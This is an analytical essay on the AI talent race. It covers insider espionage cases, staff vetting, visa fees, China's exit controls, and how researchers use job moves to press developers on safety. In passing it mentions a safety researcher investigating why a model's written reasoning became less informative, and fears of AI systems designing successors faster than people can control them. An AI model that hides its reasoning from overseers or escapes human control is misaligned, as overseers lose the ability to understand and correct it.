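In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's AI achievements had "nothing to do with" stealing trade secrets (ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026)).

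Ding's case doesn't fit well with the idea that the valuable knowledge is in the heads of a few hundred researchers. He took documents about how to connect chips, not how to train models, and he planned to build a supercomputer. His lawyers said more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the files. Prosecutors said Ding wanted more from his career than his own knowledge or skill could provide, which suggests he used the documents to make up for expertise he lacked.

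The defence argued that the documents had little value without the billions of dollars Google had spent on infrastructure. In Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026), one of Ding's lawyers compares the documents to single pieces of a complex puzzle. A defence lawyer has an incentive to play down what the client took, but the argument would be strong in the compute-limited case. The trial could not test it because the defence also said that Ding had never used the files. The "one of 10 people" pitch fits the talent-limited case a little, since Ding evidently expected investors to pay for rare expertise.

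### What other cases suggest

Several other American cases also centre on files. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) mentions former Tesla engineers accused in 2019 of taking driver-assistance code to a Chinese company. Gong Chenguang received 46 months in prison for stealing trade secrets about missile detection, and his case also had alleged links to Chinese talent programmes (California Insider's *Ex-Google Engineer Convicted of Stealing AI Infrastructure Secrets for Chinese Ventures*).

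Intelligence services pursue individuals in other fields. Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, invited aviation engineers to China, often on the pretext of giving a university lecture, and paid their travel costs. One engineer he approached worked on jet engines at GE Aviation. When the company and the FBI found out, they used the engineer's contact with Xu to lure Xu to Belgium, where police arrested him in 2018. An American court later sentenced him to 20 years in prison. In October 2026 another court sentenced two men to 30 months each in a case about Chinese attempts to recruit American military personnel, according to EconoTimes' *Two Men Sentenced to 30 Months in U.S. China Intelligence Case*.

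None of these cases involves a foreign service recruiting a leading AI researcher. That is weak evidence that it has not happened, because it is much easier for prosecutors to prove that someone downloaded files than that someone passed on ideas in conversation. Court records will therefore overrepresent stolen files relative to leaked ideas.

There is even less evidence of weight theft. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, no publicly confirmed case was known as of December 2025. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access (*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 blog article). In June the White House reportedly suspected that a China-linked group had accessed a later model, Mythos 5 (*Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access*, Washington Examiner, 2026). Both reports concern access to a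 model, which does not require a copy of its weights.

### How specialists assess the risk from insiders

*I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on personnel security, defines an insider as someone who "betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways". That covers both a researcher who takes money from a foreign intelligence service and one who leaks out of anger. *AI Integrity* (2026), which is mainly about sabotage of AI models, rates insider threats as "moderately likely" and counts people recruited by foreign intelligence among them.

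*AI Integrity* also warns about junior researchers and engineers, who work directly with training systems and weights but attract less attention than executives. Spies may therefore not concentrate only on star researchers. A star may have the best judgement about the next model, but a junior engineer with the right permissions may be a better source of weights and will probably cost less to recruit.

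*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. The group ranked a national strategy to deter foreign governments from stealing or sabotaging AI as the top priority. Better staff vetting was among the proposals but did not make the top ten. Several of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI developers. RAND, the research institute that employs some of the others, told its reviewers to check for bias.

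The specialists behind these assessments take recruitment by foreign governments seriously, but they judged the risk and did not count cases. Developers would struggle to count them because they lack the classified intelligence that governments have. Developers' security also varies. The *International AI Safety Report* found that some had committed to protecting weights against insiders, while others had made no public security commitments.

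### Vetting staff

A presidential memorandum of June 2026 (NSPM-11) directs the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies with security. This includes sharing threat intelligence and helping with staff checks, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*.

Companies find it hard to do such checks alone. In California, an employer that uses an outside investigator must tell the candidate what the inquiry covers, get written permission and provide a copy of the report on request. A spy could therefore read what the company had found. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation about access.

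Even a good security check will mostly flag innocent people if spies are rare. Suppose one of 300 researchers works for a foreign service, and a check has a 90% chance of catching a spy and a 5% chance of flagging each loyal researcher. It will probably catch the spy, but it will also flag about 15 loyal researchers. If three of them resign over it and join competitors, the developer has lost three researchers to stop one leak. That may still be worthwhile if the spy could have copied the weights, but it isn't if the spy knew only half of a training recipe that was becoming outdated.

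Just Security recommends scrutinizing employees according to their access. Most would need only simple checks, while the few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the most rigorous ones. This works well for files and weights because a company can list who has permission to open them, but it is harder to grade employees by what they know. In the talent-limited case, the researchers who know the most would also need close scrutiny, and they have the best offers from other employers.

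### Limiting what staff know and watching what they do

OpenAI limits access to knowledge through a policy it calls "information tenting". While it was developing its o1 reasoning model, only staff cleared for the project could discuss it with one another, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. The policy has frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration (City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle*). It also makes each cleared person a better target for espionage, because if only ten people know a method, a spy who learns their names can ignore everyone else.

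Monitoring can catch large downloads and unusual logins. Just Security also recommends recording what staff type into unreleased models and what the models produce, since a model can generate sensitive information that no file contains. But Ding got past Google's monitoring by copying and pasting, and a public presentation gave him away. Software cannot record what a researcher remembers, so as developers protect files and weights better, spies have more reason to approach people.

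A developer could respond by monitoring its researchers' private messages, friendships and travel. This might catch a spy, but it would also make honest employees reluctant to admit a mistake or ask a colleague for help. Researchers who can choose between several employers may prefer one that intrudes less.

### Suspicion by national origin

Nationality is easy to check, so it is tempting to use it in place of evidence about a person's conduct. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it would need a licence to give any foreign person access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide, and its own foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* noted that so many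 foreigners work on these models that a general rule of this kind might make developing them illegal.

The earlier China Initiative gives some idea of the harm broad suspicion can do. The US Justice Department started it in November 2018 to fight economic espionage and trade secret theft, but prosecutors also used it against academics who had allegedly failed to disclose Chinese posts or funding. In a 2021 MIT Technology Review article, Guo, Aloe and Hao counted 77 cases with more than 150 defendants. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and only 19 cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, although some cases were still open and some defendants were abroad and out of reach.

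One defendant in the US Justice Department's China Initiative was Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Prosecutors charged him in January 2021 over alleged failures to disclose Chinese ties and dropped the case a year later. The department ended the programme in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who led its national security division, said that grouping cases under that name had contributed to a harmful perception of bias, but that he had found no prosecution driven by prejudice.

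In *Caught in the Crossfire*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research and 61% had thought about leaving the country, though worried people may have been more likely to answer. The researchers also tracked scientists' moves using the addresses on their published papers, and found that departures of Chinese-born scientists from the United States rose by about 75% after the programme began. Around two-thirds of those who left went to China. Some of the increase was probably due to the pandemic and better jobs in China rather than the prosecutions.

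The concern persisted after the programme ended. In 2025 Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have charged Ding if the case had involved a different country (Law360's *USA v. Ding*). He later rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent.

If talent limits the race, this kind of suspicion can send valuable knowledge abroad, as spying does. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. A researcher who goes home because she feels distrusted can lawfully take her skill and general experience with her. Her new employer can use them for years, long after Ding's documents would have been out of date.

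## Visas, exit controls and the movement of researchers between countries

Governments compete for researchers too, and they have tools that companies lack. A government can attract researchers from abroad with visas, money or well-equipped laboratories. It can keep the ones it has by making them want to stay or stopping them from leaving. It can also deny researchers to a rival, which may be worth doing even if it gains none itself.

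One measure can serve two of these aims. A visa that brings a Chinese researcher to California also denies her to developers in Beijing. Exit controls, which are government limits on foreign travel or emigration by people with valuable knowledge, keep a researcher at home and deny her to other countries. But the aims can conflict. The Economist reports that in 2025 Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document its researchers' ties to Chinese institutions. That may have denied China some knowledge, but it also left more promising students for Chinese universities to recruit.

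### Why ten people could matter

If 300 researchers set the pace of AI, ten of them are only 3.3% of the total, but their move can have a larger effect on a single country. Suppose 200 work in the United States, 60 in China and 40 elsewhere. If ten move from the United States to China, the number in the United States falls by 5% and the number in China rises by 17%. The United States would then have 2.7 of these researchers for each one in China, down from 3.3.

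Ten people would be too few to notice in the statistics of a mass visa programme. The H-1B, the main American visa for skilled foreign workers, has 85,000 new places a year. The Economic Innovation Group's *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance* estimates that nearly 1,000 people in AI jobs got one in the 2024 fiscal year, about 1.1% of approvals. If 300 in every 100,000 AI workers were pace-setters, and the visas went to a random sample of AI workers, about three of those thousand recipients would be pace-setters. Selecting and admitting ten pace-setters individually would therefore bring in about as many as three years of the programme.

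The comparison makes case-by-case decisions look better than they are, because officials would have to know who the ten are, and because a visa programme also brings in students and junior staff who may lead the field in 2032. Still, individual immigration cases do affect frontier developers. Kraus (2025), in *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent*, quotes an OpenAI researcher who complained about the "brokenness" of American immigration after a colleague struggled to get a green card (a permanent residence permit).

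### Where leading researchers come from and where they work

Nobody has a list of the few hundred, so the best figures describe a much larger group, the authors of papers at NeurIPS, the leading AI conference. The Paulson Institute, a think tank, traced the careers of authors from 2019 and 2022, using the country of a person's first degree as a rough guide to origin. The Economist applied the same method to 600 papers from 2025. The figures below come from its analysis, from City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, which summarises it, and from Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*

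| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree in China | 29% | nearly 50% | 50% |
| Work in the United States | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Work in China | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Share of those with Chinese first degrees who work in China | about a third | 58% | 68% |

Over the same six years, the share who took their first degree in the United States fell from 20% to 12%. American institutions rely heavily on people from elsewhere. In 2025, about 35% of their authors had taken their first degree in China, as many as had taken it in the United States.

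These figures probably overstate China's position at the frontier. Chinese academics often need conference papers for promotion, while many of the best American researchers work for companies that publish little. The conference has also grown a lot, so a smaller American share does not necessarily mean fewer researchers in America. Figures for individual developers vary widely. The Economist found that 15% of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had a Chinese degree, though the list included marketing and design staff. A leaked list of Meta's superintelligence group described half its researchers as from China.

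Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had dropped by 89% since 2017 and by 80% in the last year alone. If 100 people moved in 2017, about 55 moved in the year before the latest count and 11 in the latest, so about half of the decline came in a single year. More AI researchers still enter the country than leave it, according to Fortune (2026).

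Tension between the United States and China seems to have had much less effect on Chinese researchers already settled in America than on those still deciding whether to come. In 2025, Sheehan and Zhuang again looked up the 100 authors in the 2019 sample who had Chinese first degrees and worked at American institutions. After six years of visa trouble, prosecutions and a pandemic, 87 were still in the United States, ten had gone to China and three had gone to other countries. Historically, about 90% of Chinese researchers who came for a doctorate stayed long term, so the tension had changed little for this group.

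Yang Zhilin, one of the ten who went to China, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. The company's Kimi models are among the best that anyone can download. Yang is only a tenth of the departures from the United States to China, but in the talent-limited case he could account for most of the American loss. The data don't show that a different visa policy would have kept him.

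### The $100,000 fee

Employers used to pay about $2,000 to $5,000 in fees for an H-1B visa. On 19 September 2025 President Trump added a $100,000 charge for new visas, saying companies had used the programme to replace Americans with cheaper workers. The charge did not apply to renewals or to foreigners already in the country on student visas, who make up a large share of new recipients.

A federal judge struck down the $100,000 H-1B visa fee on 8 June 2026 as a tax that Congress had never authorised. In July, an appeals court refused to suspend that ruling (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). But according to the law firm Littler, another district court has found that the president did have the power to impose the fee, and an appeal in that case is pending. In September, Trump extended the order for a year while the cases continued (Pavithran,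 2026, *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order*).

The government is also trying to charge the fee through another legal route. The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), a rule proposed in August, would charge $103,265 for every petition that counts towards the annual limit. Universities and non-profit research organisations fall outside that limit. Unlike the 2025 fee, the new one would also apply to people already in the United States.

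For the best-paid researchers, neither fee matters. The Economic Innovation Group estimates that the average H-1B worker in AI earns $150,000, so $100,000 is two-thirds of a year's pay. For a researcher earning $50 million a year, as Ruoming Pang may have at Meta, the same amount is less than one day's pay.

Nine months after the $100,000 H-1B fee took effect, some of the 30 most valuable American start-ups were hiring more H-1B workers than before, according to a PitchBook analysis reported in *Trump's $100K H‑1B Fee Was Meant to Slow Foreign Tech Hiring* (Bodley, 2026). PitchBook, a financial data company, attributes this to the race for AI talent and says the fee has widened the gap between the best-funded start-ups and the rest.

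The finding does not show that these companies paid the charge. Few employers did, according to Raymond, and an immigration lawyer told PitchBook that none of her clients had. They hired people who already held H-1B visas at other companies, or used routes that did not trigger the charge. The start-ups were also growing fast, so a company like Anthropic, whose staff grew more than fivefold in under two years, could hire more H-1B workers even if they made up a smaller share of its recruits.

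The fee did seem to change whom employers hired. Forum Together's *Recent Administration Policies Will Undermine the H-1B Visa Program*, an explainer critical of the policies, cites government figures showing that American consulates received 91% fewer H-1B petitions between September 2025 and May 2026 than in the same months a year earlier. Employers still filed enough petitions to fill all 85,000 places for the next fiscal year, apparently by turning from candidates abroad to candidates already in the country. For AI companies this was a fairly small adjustment, because nearly four in five new H-1B holders in AI had studied at American universities.

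The proposed rule would remove that way out, and start-ups would suffer most. *Trump's $100,000 H-1B fee could choke off startups' access to AI talent* (Nolan, 2025) cites a 2020 economics paper that found that one extra high-skilled worker raises a start-up's chance of going public within five years by 23%. Rich developers can easily afford the fee, so it could help concentrate researchers at the few companies that already have the most.

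### Selection by wage and by ability

Employers usually ask for more H-1B visas than the law allows, so the government chooses among them by lottery. Under a rule published in December 2025, a job at the highest of four wage levels gets four entries in the draw, and jobs at the lower levels get three, two and one. If each entry had an independent 20% chance of success, a worker at the lowest level would have a 20% chance of selection, compared with 59% for a worker at the highest.

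The levels compare a salary with others in the same occupation and area, not with all salaries. Kraus points out that a well-paid event planner can therefore get more entries than a young AI engineer who earns more. Kraus also cites an analysis projecting that the proposed rule would raise the median salary of recipients by only 3%. The Economic Innovation Group, which advocates ranking by wage alone instead, simulated that system for 2024 and found that the number of AI workers would have risen from about 1,000 to 3,330.

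A researcher who already has a strong record may not need an H-1B. The O-1A visa is for people of extraordinary ability in fields such as science and business. It has no annual limit or lottery, and the $100,000 fee does not apply to it. An applicant without a major international prize has to meet at least three of eight criteria, which include published research, a critical role at a distinguished organisation and high pay. A researcher can also apply for a green card through the EB-1A route without an employer's sponsorship.

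A star at a frontier developer should have little trouble showing high pay or a critical role. A junior researcher whose employer keeps her best work secret is in a harder position, because she may have few papers to show. People from countries that use up their annual share of green cards, chiefly India and China, also face a wait. Under Trump's "Gold Card" programme, an applicant pays $1 million for faster approval, but Kraus notes that Indian and Chinese applicants might still have to wait for years.

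Losing a job is riskier for a researcher on a visa. An H-1B worker who loses a job generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, and the administration has proposed abolishing this grace period. Rules like this affect how researchers move between developers within the United States, as well as across the border.

### Hiring the same people abroad

A company that cannot bring a researcher to California can employ her somewhere else. Nolan reports that a 2023 paper by Britta Glennon, a management scholar at the Wharton School, found that each visa rejection led American multinationals to hire 0.4 people abroad on average, and the most globalised companies to hire 0.9. The jobs went mainly to China, India and Canada. Google DeepMind has a large base in London, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, has moved to expand in India as visa rules change.

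If the estimate holds for frontier developers, a globalised developer will lose the equivalent of one hire when a government denies visas to ten researchers. The country loses more than the developer does, because the other nine pay taxes elsewhere and may later join or found a foreign rival.

But Glennon counted hires, and the person hired in Toronto need not be the person whom the government turned away. This hardly matters for ordinary engineers, but in the talent-limited case a developer that loses one of the 300 cannot replace her by hiring someone else in Canada. It has to hire her there, several time zones away from the team whose tacit knowledge she needs. The 0.9 figure is therefore probably too optimistic for these researchers, unless the developer already has a strong team abroad.

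### China's exit controls

The Qiming Plan, one of China's schemes for recruiting researchers from abroad, offers salaries above 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), research grants and help with housing. In 2025 China also introduced the K visa for young foreign scientists and engineers.

China has also begun to use travel restrictions to keep its AI researchers. In late May 2026 Bloomberg reported that people doing advanced AI work at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed official approval to travel abroad. China had long kept the passports of some academics, officials and state-company executives. Extending such controls to founders and researchers at private AI companies was new, according to Nusca (2026) in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, though it was unclear whether the rules depended on rank or role. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from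 DeepSeek to other private firms* adds that employers were asking top researchers to hand over their passports, on the grounds that their work might involve state or commercial secrets.

All of this coverage relies on Bloomberg's unnamed sources, and China has not published a rule on who needs permission, so it is hard to say how many researchers are affected or how often officials refuse permission. The evidence is firmer for Manus, an AI company that began in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore. In April Chinese officials ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of the company and barred its co-founders from leaving the country.

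China published its outbound investment rules on 1 June, and they took effect a month later. As quoted in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, they restrict "dispatching technical personnel across borders", organising work abroad and giving technical guidance or training across borders, where this relates to exports that China prohibits. They make it harder for a Chinese company to open an office abroad, as American companies do in Toronto. The quoted wording covers companies that send people abroad, but would not by itself stop a researcher from resigning and emigrating. China relies on the informal passport controls to prevent that.

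### Whether exit controls keep more people than they deter

Suppose that, without exit controls, five leading researchers would leave China each year and ten would return. If controls stop four of the five from leaving, China keeps four more researchers. But if the controls also deter four of the ten from returning, China has no net gain. The more researchers a country attracts back, the more it could lose by imposing exit controls.

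China has become quite successful at bringing researchers home. The Economist found that among Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees, 12% had returned by 2019 and 28% by 2025. Researchers who had recently gone back told the magazine that jobs, interesting opportunities and family now outweighed the drawbacks. They all made their decision before the controls spread in 2026. Someone like Yang considering the same move today would have to accept that he might not be able to leave again. There are no figures yet on whether fewer people are returning.

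The controls could also lead people to emigrate earlier. A doctoral student in Beijing who expects to lose her passport once she becomes important has a reason to leave before anyone is watching her. Damien Ma, who directs Carnegie China, a research centre, told a Singapore newspaper that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent.

Holding researchers' passports may still benefit China even if it doesn't raise the number of researchers. It prevents them from describing unpublished work at a foreign conference or job interview, and it keeps foreign governments from detaining them. But The Next Web observes that the controls get harder to enforce as they spread from a handful of DeepSeek staff to several thousand people. A government can keep track of 300 researchers fairly easily, so exit controls are most practical in the talent-limited case, provided officials can identify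 the right 300.

### Training researchers at home

A country that can train its own researchers has less need to import them. DeepSeek is the usual example. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* describes the company's team as entirely educated in China, and The Economist found that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model had a foreign degree.

The full list of DeepSeek's authors is more mixed. In June 2026 Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution examined 356 people behind seven DeepSeek papers. Of the 271 whose careers they could trace, 145 had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions, but just ten of the 31 people who appeared on all seven papers belonged to that group. Some of the others may have spent only a short time abroad, which would explain how a team with few foreign degrees could have so many foreign affiliations.

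Eighty of the DeepSeek authors had been affiliated with an American institution at some point. They were the most cited people in the pool, and most now work in China. Even a largely home-grown team may therefore have relied on methods that some members learned in the United States. DeepSeek might have progressed more slowly if those 80 had never gone abroad, though their high citation counts could also mean that the most able students were the most likely to go.

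Training researchers at home also takes time. An undergraduate who starts in 2026 will probably not finish a doctorate until the mid-2030s, and will still have to learn how a very large training run behaves after that. A government that loses ten pace-setters this year cannot replace them from its universities before the next few models are finished. Over a decade, though, training researchers at home may matter more than visa policy. China's share of NeurIPS authors has more than tripled since 2019, mostly because more people trained there and more of them stayed.

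### Whether rivals respond in kind

When one country makes itself less attractive to researchers, others try to recruit them. In its 2025 budget, Canada announced a faster immigration route for holders of American H-1B visas, a direct response to American policy. Britain set up a £54 million fund to recruit leading researchers. Like bidding between companies, such offers mostly move researchers around without increasing their total number.

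Exit controls are harder to copy, and the United States has less reason to try. Kraus cites an estimate that about 72% of elite AI researchers took their first degree outside the country. If three leading researchers arrive for every one who leaves, an American exit ban that deterred more than a third of the arrivals would lose the country more leading researchers than it kept, even if it stopped every departure.

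Milder controls are easier to imagine. In his article for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Alexander Yen rejects Chinese-style controls but suggests that governments could ask for cooling-off periods, repayment clauses or reports on later employment when public money has helped to train someone. He says that nobody has publicly reported a high-profile move from a Western AI company to a Chinese one, but Wu Yonghui's move from Google DeepMind to ByteDance seems to be one. More such moves would strengthen the case for these rules.

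Governments may also restrict foreigners' access instead of their own citizens' movement, as the US Commerce Department briefly did with two Anthropic models in June 2026. Such restrictions can feed the other side's fears. Chinese officials reportedly warned AI entrepreneurs against visiting the United States, partly because the officials feared that Americans would detain the entrepreneurs as bargaining chips. Fewer researchers may cross the Pacific as a result, even if neither government copies the other's policy.

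If researchers travelled less, know-how would spread more slowly, so a country's lead would last longer. Each side would also know less about the other's progress, so a government could easily overestimate its rival, as happened in the missile race of the 1950s, and press its developers to hurry.

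## What power researchers gain over safety through their choice of employer

Researchers with several job offers can threaten to leave unless their employer tests its next model for longer, lets outsiders inspect it or stops lobbying against regulation. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes a small group of elite researchers who challenge executives at OpenAI and other developers. One OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives have to put safety first and accept regulation if they want to keep their best people.

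If the investor is right, a shortage of talent could make the race safer without a new law or treaty. That conclusion needs five premises:

1. The key researchers are hard to replace.
2. They can leave at a cost they can bear.
3. Enough of them want more safety.
4. Employers give way to keep them.
5. The concession does not just shift the dangerous work to a rival.

Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold. A researcher may be irreplaceable but have too much money tied up in her employer to leave, or she may be rich and free to leave but want AI development to go faster.

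### "If I don't, someone else will"

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had done pretraining research for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) reports Coxon's view that researchers see the dangers clearly but carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. Others carry on because they expect a colleague to take over their work, and whether they are right depends on how easily they can be replaced.

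Suppose a researcher's work over a year brings her employer's next model forward by 20 days. If the company can replace her at once with someone who would bring it forward by 19 days, her resignation delays the model by one day. If the best available replacement would bring it forward by only 8 days, the delay is 12 days. If the company also needs six months to find that person, the delay is 16 days. When talent is scarcer, she has less reason to stay on the grounds that someone else would do the work anyway.

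Suppose a researcher leaves developer A and quits frontier work altogether. In the talent-limited case, A fills the vacancy by hiring from B, and B fills its own by hiring from C, which finds nobody. The industry now has 299 pace-setting researchers instead of 300. If she joins a rival instead, there are still 300. And if Sam Altman is right that many thousands of people could do the work given the chance, one of them can take the open position, and the loss lasts only until the newcomer has learned the work.

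Managers will compare what they would lose if researchers left with what they would lose by meeting the researchers' demands. Suppose a developer has 100 researchers who set its pace, expects to finish its next model in ten months, and progresses at a speed proportional to the research they do. Some of them threaten to quit unless it adds a month of safety testing. A manager who cares only about speed will refuse unless the walkout would delay the model by more than a month.

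| Quality of the replacements | Researchers who would have to quit |
|---|---|
| No replacements available | 10 |
| Half as productive | 19 |
| Nine-tenths as productive | 91 |

A small group therefore has power only if its members are very hard to replace. Otherwise, nearly everyone has to walk out together to have that power. Better AI research systems would move a developer towards the bottom row.

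Few individuals seem able to stop a large developer's progress by leaving on their own. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left in 2024, as did Jan Leike, who had led a team with him on controlling superhuman AI, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI is still one of the leading developers, though it might have moved faster if Sutskever had stayed.

### What it costs to leave

Developers pay researchers partly in shares that vest, or become theirs, only after they have worked there for a set time. Anthropic's staff have to stay six months before any shares vest, and Coxon left after four, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. He kept his OpenAI shares. Giving up the Anthropic shares made his warning more credible because, as he pointed out, he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic.

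Suppose a researcher gets $20 million in shares that vest evenly over four years. If she quits after one year, she gives up $15 million. A rival can make up the loss, but nobody will if she leaves the industry. Unvested shares therefore discourage researchers from quitting frontier AI work more than they discourage them from moving to a rival.

The most sought-after researchers may lose the least by resigning, since Curi reports that they get favourable vesting schedules. Many others, like the OpenAI employees who sold shares in October 2025, can live on what they have already earned. But employees who keep shares after leaving have a reason to hope the company does well, and perhaps to leave quietly. A researcher on an H-1B visa who resigns without another job lined up may have to leave the country.

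Researchers also depend on their employers' compute, and only a handful of companies can offer enough of it. Changing jobs helps a researcher who objects to one developer's conduct, but it doesn't help those who object to every developer's conduct, and they may leave the industry instead, as Coxon did.

Safety researchers may be the most dependent on their employers, because the newest models exist only inside the companies. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, had been investigating why the written reasoning of its latest models had become less informative about them. He could not easily continue that work outside the company.

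### Whether the researchers who matter most want more safety

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier" by 29 July 2026, the day after its publication. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They were particularly worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them.

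*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by the three dismissed researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, counts 394 people at OpenAI among the signatories. Even if all 300 supposed pace-setters worked at OpenAI and signed, 94 of these signatories would be outside the group. The overlap is probably much smaller than 300, but nobody has published a count.

Some signatories direct frontier research, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, whom Meta had hired from OpenAI in 2025. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed along with several of his co-founders.

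Amodei signed the statement without staff having to threaten to resign. It did not ask any company to slow down, so signing required no change at Anthropic. His support also made signing safer for his staff, so the number of signatures is a poor guide to how many would risk their jobs. The executives' signatures do suggest that they would also like the option of going slower. If so, staff mainly need to help them deal with their fear of rivals rather than win them over.

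Political donations are slightly better evidence of what employees want, because they cost money. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that OpenAI workers' donations aligned more with Anthropic's politics than with their own leadership's. But a donor who wants the government to regulate AI may still not want her own team to miss a deadline.

Much of the open pressure comes from safety staff. When Leike left OpenAI, he said its safety culture and processes had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Losing people like him may not delay the next model. Suppose 80 of a developer's 100 researchers build models and 20 work on safety. If the 20 safety researchers resign, the other 80 can work at the same speed, or even release sooner because fewer people are asking for tests. If 20 of the model-builders resign and the company can't replace them,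 a model that would have taken ten months takes more than thirteen.

Safety researchers have more leverage when the company cannot sell a model without them. Customers or regulators may insist on tests, or the model may behave too badly to release.

Coxon built models, so his case suggests that concern extends beyond safety teams. Curi writes that the outspoken group includes some of the world's best-paid and most sought-after scientists, but the article names only Coxon. Whether many others like him would leave is the least certain part of the argument, because researchers who are content or undecided have little reason to make their views public.

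Resignations also change the balance of opinion among the staff who remain. If 40 of 100 researchers want more caution and 20 of those 40 leave, the share who want it falls from 40% to 25%. The other researchers will find the next petition easier to ignore.

### When employers have given way

OpenAI's staff won outright against the board in November 2023, but they used their power to restore Sam Altman as chief executive. The board of the non-profit that controlled the company had dismissed him for not being "consistently candid". TBPN Digest (2025), summarising Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist*, lists among the board's grievances that he had misrepresented safety approvals for improvements to GPT-4, the company's main model at the time.

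Abrams and Williams (2023) reported in *OpenAI uprising offers a critical lesson on maintaining employee confidence in leadership* that hundreds of employees took Altman's side within days. More than 700 of about 770 eventually signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Microsoft, which had money and compute, offered to hire them all. Altman was back within a week, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

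The first two premises held here about as well as they ever could. No company could have replaced almost all its staff, and Microsoft's offer made leaving easy. But the staff had other aims besides safety. Nearly 800 employees stood to profit from an upcoming share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Some may have signed because almost everyone around them had, and others may have believed that the board was wrecking the company without a good explanation. Researchers can clearly overrule the people who formally control a developer, but in this case they overruled a board whose stated duty was to humanity.

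In 2026 staff won a smaller concession from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. He and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political fundraising group that backs pro-AI candidates for Congress. The group had said the couple would give another $25 million in early 2026. Employees criticised the first gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June Brockman told staff on Slack that he had no plans to give more and felt terrible that the group had become "so much of a distraction for people here".

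Brockman's message is good evidence that employees' feelings mattered to him. Lovely (2026) credits the employees in the headline, *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*. But Brockman had other reasons too. He had said in May that he disagreed with some of the group's spending, and OpenAI had just publicly distanced itself from outside political groups. Guardrails Alliance, a rival political group, said pressure had come from both inside and outside the company.

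In July, after Brockman's message, some OpenAI employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for Guardrails Alliance. If their complaints stopped the second gift, they kept roughly a hundred times as much money from Leading the Future as they pledged to its rival. But Leading the Future also had $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which OpenAI employees had no obvious way to influence.

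Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had also helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company welcomed internal debate but based its positions mainly on how quickly its technology was advancing. People close to the companies said executives had come to expect some regulation and wanted to shape it. All of these pressures favoured working with lawmakers, so it is hard to say how much the staff achieved.

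None of these concessions required OpenAI to finish a model later, and one saved Brockman $25 million. An employer that drops a donation to keep its staff happy might still refuse to delay a product by two months, because the delay would hurt it far more in a race.

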